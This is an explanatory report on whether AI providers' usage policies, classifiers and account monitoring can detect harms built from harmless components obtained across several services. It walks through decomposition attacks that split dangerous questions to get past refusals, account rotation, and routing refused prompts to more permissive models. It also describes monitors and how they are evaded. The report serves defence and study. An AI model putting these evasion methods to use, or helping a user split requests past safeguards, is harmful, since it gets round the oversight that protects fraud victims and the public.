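# Can each AI provider's usage policy catch harms that arise only when services are combined?

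## What a usage policy covers and how harmless services combine into harm

A usage policy is the set of rules that an AI provider, a company that runs an AI model or tool as a service, sets for its customers. The provider enforces these rules through refusals, filters, monitoring and bans. Each provider writes rules for its own service and can monitor only what happens there. But a person can combine outputs or actions from several services, none of which looks harmful alone, into something that none of the providers would knowingly have helped to make. The result is a combined harm, and each output or action is a component, which may be a text, a program, a permission to read a file, or a chemical.

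### What the rules contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish their usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three tiers. The first lists prohibitions that bind every user, from weapons and malware to election interference. The second sets requirements for high-risk uses such as medical, legal or credit advice, where a qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it. The third gives guidelines for particular products, including AI agents, which are programs in which a model takes actions such as browsing or sending mail. The current text took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. The policy binds people who type into Claude, Anthropic's model, as well as developers who build products on Claude and the customers of those products.

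OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are shorter, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter still. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. All three companies forbid fraud and spam, and Anthropic also explicitly bans websites that mimic legitimate ones.

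Anthropic's usage policy also covers more than single requests. Customers may not coordinate malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection or use Claude to bypass other platforms' guardrails or terms. They are responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. At least one provider's written policy therefore already forbids much of the conduct that contributes to a combined harm.

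Most large developers also have a frontier safety policy. It describes how the company will test its own models for abilities that could cause severe harm, most often help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what protections it will add once a model crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies. These policies mostly don't cover ordinary fraud, so the usage policy has to deal with it.

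### What each layer of enforcement can observe

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call the usual arrangement defence in depth, meaning that developers stack several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. The safeguards behind a usage policy differ considerably in how much they examine.

The innermost layer is the model's own training, which teaches it to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's public statement of intended behaviour as a target for training, and doesn't claim that current models meet it perfectly. A model decides whether to refuse based on the conversation and any files or tool results that came with it. It has no record of what the same person asked a rival's model earlier, and no information about where its answer will go next.

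Classifiers are detectors, separate from the model, that score traffic for signs of forbidden content. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, describes a system aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little computing power reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. An earlier version judged inputs and outputs separately. When Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads the two together, successful attempts to get round the safeguards fell by more than half in human testing, because an answer that looks harmless by itself can look quite different beside the question. The finished system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic. A classifier can therefore be very good at judging an exchange, but it has no information about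 anything outside that exchange.

Staff and automated tools can also review a customer's activity over many sessions (account-level monitoring). At Anthropic, a Safeguards team does this. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the team as a mix of specialists in policy, enforcement, engineering and threat intelligence. How far back such a team can look depends on what data the provider keeps, and Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* is unusually specific about this. By default, Google may log a customer's prompts only when its automatic classifiers detect something suspicious, and it stores them for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default, and others may apply to opt out. A request that contributes to a combined harm typically sets off no classifier, so under these rules Google will usually have no log of it.

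Google keeps every prompt and response for up to 30 days when customers use its most capable class of models, which it designates "Advanced AI". This class includes Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google must also let Google share that data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both companies then see the same traffic, but it still comes from only one service.

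A provider sees even less when people use its model through a developer's product. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that developers assign an ID to each of their users, but lets them decide whether to pass those IDs on. Without the IDs, thousands of people may look to Anthropic like one busy account. OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, so it at least knows who the intermediaries are.

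A ban is the last step in enforcing a usage policy. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated detection and human review, followed by notices to the user, restrictions after repeated violations, and a right of appeal. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but that figure includes breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions, so it doesn't measure misuse alone. A ban closes an account at one company, but the person behind it keeps whatever they have already obtained and can take the next request to another provider.

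Almost none of this applies to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can use and modify these models without oversight by the original developer. Only the trained refusals come with the files, and users can remove those with further training.

### Three forms of combined harm

A fraudster can use three services to collect money for a business that does not exist, leaving people who pay with nothing. The fraudster asks an AI model for a web page with a payment form, suitable for a small business. A second AI service translates a polite message inviting people to visit the page, and a third company, which sells marketing data, supplies a mailing list. Each provider receives a routine, lawful request.

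If the fraudster used Anthropic's service to write the page and Google's to translate it, they broke both companies' policies, since both forbid using their services for fraud whatever the individual request looks like. The rules already cover this case, but neither company received anything that would reveal the breach.

Combined harms take three forms, which differ in who can notice them. In the first, one person uses several AI models and carries the pieces between them by hand, so only that person ever has all the pieces. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated early on, with models that are now old, that testing each model separately for misuse is inadequate.

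Alternatively, the fraudster could give the whole task to one agent, which would call a page builder, a translator and a list seller in turn. Usage rules still apply to the agent. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), for example, repeats the ban on using it to defraud, scam or spam. Each tool's supplier still sees only the call to its own tool, though whoever runs the agent may see much more.

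An AI service can also be combined with a non-AI one, such as the mailing list seller in the fraud example. Similarly, a model may explain a laboratory technique while a supplier ships the material. Such companies can't see the user's conversation with the AI and may not know that AI was involved, but they often have information the AI provider lacks, such as a delivery address or order history.

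Services can combine to cause harm that nobody intended. Suppose an office agent may read personnel files through one tool and post to the firm's public website through another, and an employee asks it to put up a staff directory. Both permissions are reasonable, but the agent publishes the staff's home addresses. Accidents like this call for different remedies from fraud. A fraudster will try to hide the link between the components by splitting, which means spreading requests over several accounts or sellers so that the whole is not visible from any one of them. The employee hides nothing, and the firm's own records probably show everything that happened. The threat of a ban may deter some fraudsters, but it does not prevent accidents. Anthropic's rule that users answer for their agents establishes who is responsible, but it does not make the harm easier to foresee.

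### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

Providers enforce their usage policies by testing each output, exchange or account. But harm depends on the whole set of components and on what somebody does with them, so the set may be harmful even if each component is harmless and passes the test.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved this formally for AI agents. Spera describes an agent by the set of capabilities it holds, and adds rules of the form "whoever holds everything in this group can also obtain that". The closure of a set, written cl, is everything an agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. Take three capabilities, u1, u2 and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule: u1 and u2 together yield f. Then:

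- cl({u1}) = {u1}
- cl({u2}) = {u2}
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}

An inspector who examines the two agents separately will pass both. Together they reach the forbidden goal.

Checking agents one at a time is not enough when a rule requires two capabilities at once to unlock another, because one agent may have the first and another agent the second. Better design of either agent will not help. If every rule required only one capability, separate checks would be enough, since anything two agents could reach together, one of them could already reach alone.

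Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the underlying observation is old. Security engineers have known for decades that harmless permissions can add up to a dangerous one. Part of the paper's newer contribution is a measurement of 900 recorded runs of multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% of which contained at least one "and"-type dependency. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how common the structure is in agents' work, not how often it leads to harm.

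The fraud is also harder to catch than the theorem suggests. Spera's framework starts with a list of forbidden goals and a full set of rules, so anyone who knows all the capabilities can compute whether a forbidden goal is within reach. But an honest new shop might also order the web page, the translated message and the mailing list. They are part of a fraud because there is nothing for sale, and inspecting all three would not reveal that. Jones and colleagues summarize a similar argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that safety depends on the context in which someone deploys a model. A provider may therefore not know the other components, the purpose, or both. Providers could learn about the components by sharing data, but they would have to learn the purpose some other way, perhaps from victims' complaints or from a bank that notices where the money goes.

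If providers judge each component separately, they can stop every harmful combination only by refusing at least one component of each to everyone, including honest customers. Refusing to make any web pages would stop this fraud, and so would refusing all translation. Such a refusal may be justified for a rare component with few lawful uses, but it would be absurd for a translated paragraph.

The usual comparison is with chemical precursors, substances that have lawful uses but can also be used to make a drug, an explosive or a weapon, because the seller of one ingredient is in much the same position as a provider that sees one component. Governments have controlled precursors for decades, so there is a record of what happens when the law targets particular ingredients.

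### Four views on what to do

Some people would rely on each provider, because they expect most offenders to be careless or to return to the same service, where the provider can detect them, especially if it judges the account and not just the request. Others want providers to share what they see of the same actor, which is called cross-provider monitoring. A third group wants governments to list the dangerous capabilities and license access to them, much as they do with chemical precursors. A fourth would put the controls where the harm is done, at the bank that moves the victim's payment, the mailing service that delivers the message, or the laboratory supplier that ships the order. Bengio and colleagues allow for something like this in their outermost layer of defence, which is society's capacity to resist and recover from harm.

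Much of the disagreement is about facts. If the people behind combined harms mostly stay with one provider, pooling information across providers adds little. If they do the incriminating part on an open-weight model they run themselves, neither a single provider nor a pool of them will see it. A list of dangerous components is useful only if someone can identify them in advance and offenders cannot find substitutes. Controls at the point of harm work only if there is such a point and somebody is in charge of it. A fraud has to collect money, which gives banks a chance to stop it, but a false rumour can spread without passing through any bank. Even people who agreed on all the facts could differ over how much refusal, delay and loss of privacy honest customers should bear.

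## The view that each provider can catch enough on its own

People who would rely on each provider accept that no company sees the whole of a combined harm, but they argue that one company will often see enough to catch it. They say a serious harm usually includes a step that a person can't manage with freely available tools. The person has to ask a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market, for help with that step, and the model's provider receives the request. The person will probably need help more than once, which gives the provider a record of requests to examine together. Because the provider already holds that record, nobody's conversations have to go to a competitor or a government.

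### Where the difficult step goes

The claim about difficulty has some experimental support. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured uplift, or how much more a person can do with a service than without it. A small open-weight model played the attacker, and its uplift was its success rate with a stronger model's help minus its success rate alone. The researchers generated thousands of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and kept fifty that weak models usually got wrong, that safety-trained models refused, and that several strong models willing to respond answered the same way.

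The small model alone did about as well as random guessing. GPT-5 refused nearly every question when asked directly and got 1.3% right. When the small model split each question into parts, sent the parts to GPT-5 and combined the replies, it got 45.3% right, or 50.6% after extra training in dividing questions. Guessing accounts for some of that score. But splitting made the results worse on biology questions that strong models don't refuse, so the gain on the dangerous questions came from information in GPT-5's replies.

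In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with difficult cybersecurity exercises. An open-weight model solved none of the exercises alone, but it solved between 36.7% and 40.0% of them when it directed agents running on GPT-5.2. In both experiments, the stronger model's provider would have received the requests that made the added successes possible.

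A provider has this advantage only while open-weight models are behind. According to the 2025 benchmark, the gap has historically been six months or more but is closing. Many combined harms are easy to carry out anyway, and a model on a laptop could write the web page and translated message for the fake shop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes hacking, surveillance and weapons work on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may explain this, but the cases also suggest that less capable models were good enough for much of the work.

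A provider that receives the difficult step still has to recognise it. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried to obtain the components of a phishing attack and of an incendiary weapon from nine models. The average success rate was 18.7% when a single request covered all the components, 26% when they were requested one at a time in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each was requested in a fresh session. Splitting the request made little difference with some models, including GPT-5.4. On average, though, the models refused less often when they had less context, and account-level monitoring is meant to make up for that.

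### Judging the account

Anthropic has monitored accounts in this way since October 2024, when it launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. A single click won't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

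In Anthropic's system, a model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (word fragments). The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report gives a level of harm and cites particular interactions. Staff check those interactions before they warn or ban anyone. Reviewers judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough for this purpose and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues don't give the share of harmful users the system misses, but Anthropic reports that its investigators have used the method to find harms its standard detection had missed.

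OpenAI also looks beyond single requests. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI's automated systems analyse users' behaviour as well as their content. For cybersecurity, OpenAI acts when suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes set thresholds.

The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues includes published results for a method that costs less to run. A filter scores each of a user's requests for harm as it arrives, and the system keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests in a buffer, however old they are. After each new request, a classifier reads the buffer, ordered from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the requests together amount to misuse. If they do, the provider blocks the user. If the classifier read only the most recent requests, which would be simpler, a run of innocent ones would push the incriminating ones out of view.

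The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. For Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, moving from single requests to the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, which means it still misranked about one in seven pairs of harmful and innocent cases. For Llama-Guard-3-8B, a smaller safety filter that the researchers had trained on split requests, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

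They attribute the difference to the larger model's better use of the information it is given. Working out what thirty requests have in common takes more understanding than recognising one suspicious request. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, found a similar pattern with single prompts. GPT-4, when simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, beat all the specialised filters they tested. Both papers used models that are now old, so a provider with a current model could probably do better.

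Mixing in many innocent requests still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier that Brown and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that the buffer always holds a user's worst thirty requests, and an innocent person's worst thirty will look more alarming the more they use the service.

### Counting components instead of suspicious requests

Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman proposed in August 2026, records what users have obtained and ignores what they say they want. Before monitoring begins, experts choose the harms to watch for and list the components that each requires. After every session, a model reads the AI's outputs and marks each listed component that the session produced. The marks carry over to the user's later sessions. The system flags the user when the marks cover a set fraction of the components of any one harm.

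Suppose experts had listed the fake shop from the previous section as a harm with three components: a payment page, a translated invitation and a mailing list. One user's record might build up like this:

- A session that writes the payment page: 1, 0, 0
- A session of homework help: 0, 0, 0
- A session that translates the invitation: 0, 1, 0
- The user's accumulated record: 1, 1, 0

Magnet would flag this user if two of the three components were enough. The homework session added nothing to the record, and fifty more like it or a second copy of the page wouldn't either, so dilution should do less damage here than it does to a shortlist of suspicious text. But an honest shopkeeper would have the same record. Isak and Dressman suggest that a provider can add intent as a separate signal. Without that signal, the method suits components that few honest people need. If the user had ordered the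 translation from another company, one company's record would be 1, 0, 0 and the other's 0, 1, 0, and neither would flag anything.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. They took the innocent material from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

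| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session singly | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages across sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% (implied by the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet's recall is only three points higher than the shortlist's, a difference of about five scenarios if half of the 336 were attacks. Magnet does clearly better against an attacker who floods the record with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the shortlist caught 43% of attacks and Magnet caught 66%.

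The F1 scores are useful for comparing these detectors, but they don't show how reliable a flag would be in real use. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) avoid F1 in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* because the score depends on how common harmful cases are, and misuse is far rarer in real traffic than in a test built to study it.

Isak and Dressman acknowledge that their test was narrow. They tracked a single user ID and assumed the attacker would not open other accounts. Each attack used only one model family, and they expect attacks spread across several families to succeed more often. They studied only two kinds of harm, and Magnet can detect only harms that somebody has written down in advance.

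Magnet is in effect a list of precursors that one company applies to its own customers. A reviewer can see why it flagged someone, because the flag shows how many of a harm's components the person has. Anthropic's summarising monitor works from looser instructions. Sumers and colleagues gave it a description of known harms and told it to report anything else that looked plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors that the description didn't cover.

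### When one person has several accounts

The buffer and Magnet both depend on knowing which sessions belong to the same person. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but they point out that each new account may need another payment method or identity check, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. The problem also arises inside other companies' products. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes blocks on individual users of a developer's app and asks developers to stop blocked users from opening a new account.

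A provider can also look for related activity without knowing who is behind it. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that identifies patterns across many users' conversations while protecting their privacy. Anthropic has used it to find coordinated misuse that could not be seen in any single conversation.

Brown and colleagues built a system in 2026 that does something similar in real time. An ordinary monitor scores each request, and the system then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. About 99% of traffic skips this slower check.

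In a test with ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the system caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of innocent conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75.0%, with 2.72% wrongly refused. At a hundred to one, with 1.47% of innocent conversations wrongly refused, the system caught 65.8% of campaigns and the monitor caught 55%. A large provider would have a far higher proportion of innocent traffic, and the researchers found that the system's advantage narrows as that proportion grows.

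They also had six people attack the monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. The six used 1,159 user IDs between them but tended to reuse variants of the same attack, and the monitor flagged them more often as related activity built up across sessions. This is the best experimental evidence that people who come back leave patterns, although the testers were few and worked on a fixed set of exercises. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. When a service could not link accounts to one actor, none of the ten policies they tested stopped split tasks without blocking too many innocent requests.

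A provider also has to flag the person before they have every component, but flagging the first odd request would interrupt a lot of honest work. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitors on single conversations and gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the point when the harmful goal was completed. The monitors they designed to judge the agent's actions separated split attacks from innocent conversations well, with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at flagging the attacks within that interval.

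### What Anthropic has learned from its own records

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so the sample doesn't represent all of Anthropic's bans. They extracted 13,873 observations from summaries of each account's activity and gave every account a risk score out of 100. The score included up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model and interface could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage.

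The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their analysis of what distinguished the riskiest accounts is more useful to a provider deciding what to monitor. The number of techniques a person used correlated only weakly with the risk score, and technical skill, itself part of the score, correlated only weakly with the rest of it. The best marker was lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Some of that difference exists because the scoring gives such activity a high weight.

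The one account holder with the maximum score, who ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk account holders. The campaign stood out because it used a system in which Claude carried out successive stages of the attack by itself. A provider reading one request at a time could easily miss this, because it is a feature of the whole operation. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers and extended its internal probes to cover the behaviour that marked high-risk accounts.

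A company can therefore learn a lot from its own cases about what to look for. But a study of banned accounts covers only people the company caught, so it can't estimate how many the company missed. It also can't explain why only 6.5% of these accounts used Claude for lateral movement. The other users may have given up, continued by hand or turned to another model, and Anthropic's records would look the same in each case.

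The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report show how much a provider can learn from users' accounts. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to request quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Those requests looked mundane, but the same person also had Claude write briefings that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. In another investigation, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for armed drones, although eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

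Detection sometimes came late. A group in Yemen split its work on guided weapons across many sessions so that no single session showed the full aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but by the time the company banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and built simulation software that runs without Claude.

Not every ban lasted. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down accounts belonging to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The platform could already send a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse, and its software included a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject reached Claude. The operator went on to route biology prompts routinely to more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* also notes that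 threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic can't monitor requests it never receives, and the ones this operator diverted were the most likely to expose its customers.

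## The view that providers must pool what they see

People who want providers to pool their records argue that a refusal or a ban mostly sends the customer to another company. The operator of the covert virology platform deliberately used more permissive models for the prompts that Claude would refuse. Unless Anthropic warned them, the companies running those models had no reason to know that another provider had already banned this customer.

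A more careful person can divide the work among several providers from the start and never be banned. Better monitoring inside each company won't help much then, because the other providers hold the rest of the evidence.

One company's records can't show how many banned customers move to a competitor. Comparing records across companies would be the most direct way to find out.

### Combining three partial records

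Suppose experts have listed five components for some harm. Three providers each run a detector like Magnet, which marks the components that a customer has obtained, and each detector raises an alarm at four. One person uses all three providers:

| Record | Components obtained | Count | Alarm at four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 1 and 2 | 2 | No |
| Provider B | 3 | 1 | No |
| Provider C | 4 and 5 | 2 | No |
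| All three combined | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 5 | Yes |

The combined record is the union of the three sets, A ∪ B ∪ C, and has five members, although no single set has more than two. A and C could each have caught this person independently by lowering their alarm thresholds to two, but they would then flag every honest customer who had any two of the components.

A pool can work without every provider. A and C together hold four components, which is enough, while A and B together hold only three. If C were an open-weight model on the person's own computer, A and B could share everything they had and still have too little to raise an alarm.

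Pooling also combines the records of honest customers. Suppose each component appears in 10% of honest customers' records at each provider, independently of the others, and everyone uses all three providers. If providers keep separate records and raise an alarm at four components, about 0.14% of honest customers would trigger one. In the pool, the chance that a customer has a given component rises from 10% to 27.1% (1 − 0.9³), and about 2.1% of honest customers would trigger an alarm, roughly fifteen times as many. Raising the threshold to five would bring the figure back down to about 0.15%, but a customer who meant harm would then have all five components before anyone noticed.

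Rare components lead to far fewer false alarms. If each appeared in one record in a thousand, fewer than one honest customer in a billion would reach four components, even in the pool. The true figures would be higher because real components tend to occur together. A shopkeeper who needs a payment page, for example, may well need a mailing list too. Still, the difference is a reason to pool records of unusual laboratory techniques before records of web pages and translations.

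### Recognising the same customer

The three providers can combine their records only if they can tell which ones belong to the same person. For this they need a join key, an identifier that two companies both hold, such as an email address, phone number or payment card. None of these is very reliable. Anyone can open a new email account in minutes, and a free AI account may not require a card. IP addresses are even less precise, since everyone in an office may share one. When people reach a model through a developer's product, the provider may have no identifier for them.

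Even with a good join key, providers would not want to give competitors their customer lists. Hashing the identifiers is one partial solution. A hash function turns an email address into a string of characters that looks random. The same address always gives the same string, so two companies can compare strings without exchanging addresses, and nobody can run the function backwards to recover an address.

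But a company can hash every address it has come across and look for matches in the other company's list. Phone numbers are even easier to recover, because a computer can quickly hash every ten-digit number. Hashing therefore gives little protection against a partner determined to identify someone.

Private set intersection is a stronger method, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. In one version, each company picks a secret number. Company A converts each email address into a number, raises that to the power of its own secret and sends the result to B, which raises it to the power of B's secret. B's list goes through the same steps in the opposite order. If an address became the number 5 and the secrets were 3 and 7, both routes would give the same answer:

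(5³)⁷ = (5⁷)³ = 5²¹

The companies compare only these final values. If two values match, the same customer is on both lists. A company learns nothing useful from a value with no match, because it can't undo the other company's secret. Real systems use very large secret numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a very large prime, which makes the calculation impractical to reverse.

Each provider could enter only the customers with at least one marked component, and the providers could exchange marks after finding a match. More elaborate versions can calculate whether the combined marks reach four and reveal only the answer. A provider could still cheat by adding addresses to its list to learn whether a competitor had marked them.

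Neither method helps if the person gives each company a different email address, phone number and card. Sun and colleagues' experiment showed that split tasks are hard to stop even within a single service when it can't link accounts. Across several services, pooling will probably miss people who take care to keep their accounts separate, though it can more easily match those who don't. This weakness matters less if most offenders are careless, but a single provider also has the best chance of catching careless offenders.

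### Agreeing on what to count and who acts

Providers would also need the same list of components and the same standard for marking them. If A saw components 1 and 2, B saw 2, and C saw 1 and 2, the counts would add up to five although the person had only two components. Pooling would avoid this mistake only if all three companies described the components in the same way. Somebody would have to write the list and keep it secure, since a complete list of a weapon's components would help anyone who wanted to build one.

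Finally, someone must be entitled to act on the alarm. Provider B knows only that its customer ordered one harmless item. It could close the account because of what A and C reported, but it couldn't check their evidence without reading the customer's conversations with them. To keep a human check like the one Anthropic's staff make before a ban, a pool would have to move some conversations between companies or give them to a neutral reviewer, and competition and privacy law would limit both. Less intrusively, an alarm could prompt each provider to review its own records again. That might reveal a purpose someone had overlooked, but it would find nothing if all three records were innocuous.

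### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The large AI companies already have a body for sharing information, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, describes the agreement as narrowly scoped to major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyber threats.

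The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, names the six members that share information under the agreement: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members may share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, or tampering with training data.
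- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who might be responsible and technical signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern:** things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

Someone who gets a web page from one member and a translation from another falls outside all three categories. They have not exploited a weakness or attacked a model, and neither model did anything unusual. Even a person working towards a biological weapon might fall outside them if each request was routine. The third category would let Anthropic tell OpenAI what Claude can do in a laboratory, but that is different from telling it what a particular customer has obtained.

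The threats category comes closest to cross-provider monitoring. The agreement also restricts members to certain uses of what they receive, including profiling threat actors and improving systems that detect possible misuse. A company could perhaps warn the others about a customer who had repeatedly tried to jailbreak its model. But it would first have to identify that customer as a threat, and in the five-component example no provider has any reason to do so.

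Nothing in the Forum's announcement, brief or progress report describes members joining the histories of ordinary accounts, or mentions a join key or private matching. The agreement gives companies a useful way to tell each other about dangers they have recognised, but a combined harm is hard to catch because nobody has recognised it yet.

The information members have exchanged fits this reading. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, meaning requests with both lawful and harmful uses, in biology and cybersecurity. That work might eventually provide part of a shared vocabulary of components. The Forum reports that sharing has improved safety and security at member firms, but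 gives no figures for how much they shared or how much misuse this stopped.

The Forum defends its "deliberately narrow" scope in the May brief. It argues that a vague mandate can overwhelm participants with information that has no clear relevance to them, and that companies will share less if they fear legal liability or losing ground to competitors. This makes sense for jailbreaks, because a single report is useful by itself. But each component of a combined harm looks irrelevant until somebody compares it with the others, so a system designed to exclude seemingly irrelevant information would exclude most of what the five-component alarm needs.

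The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier AI companies and is exploring what it could share with governments. Wider membership would help with jailbreaks and known threats, but the agreement still wouldn't cover account histories.

### Sharing against model copying

AI companies have shared information about customers they had in common when those customers were copying their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to train other models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic attributes them to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek.

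These campaigns split their requests across many accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless on its own. Anthropic recognised the pattern because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. In some cases, industry partners confirmed seeing the same actors behave the same way on their own platforms.

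So companies can recognise an actor across providers, at least when it is large and they are looking for it. Anthropic also began sending technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying.

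Stopping the copying was harder than recognising it. The companies doing it bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Providers that pooled only account identifiers would have had to identify the same people again after each ban, so details that carry over to a new account, such as payment methods, are more useful.

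The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covered weapons and cyberattacks a year before the reported cooperation on copying, which suggests that companies did not begin sharing only when their own interests were at stake. There is also a public-safety case for that cooperation. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that malicious actors could reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures, and Anthropic makes a similar argument about weapons and surveillance.

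Even so, the clearest public example of providers matching the same actors across their services concerns competitors copying their models, which threatens their own business. The victims of a fake shop, by contrast, are mostly strangers to the provider whose model wrote the web page. That provider would bear the cost and legal risk of sharing what it saw, while other people would benefit. Companies may therefore need more than goodwill to extend this cooperation to ordinary fraud.

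Combined harms would also be harder to detect, because the methods that found the copying campaigns depended on volume and repetition. Those campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, many of them repetitive. A person who assembles five components may need only five requests, each quite different from the others.

### Exchanges for incidents and software flaws

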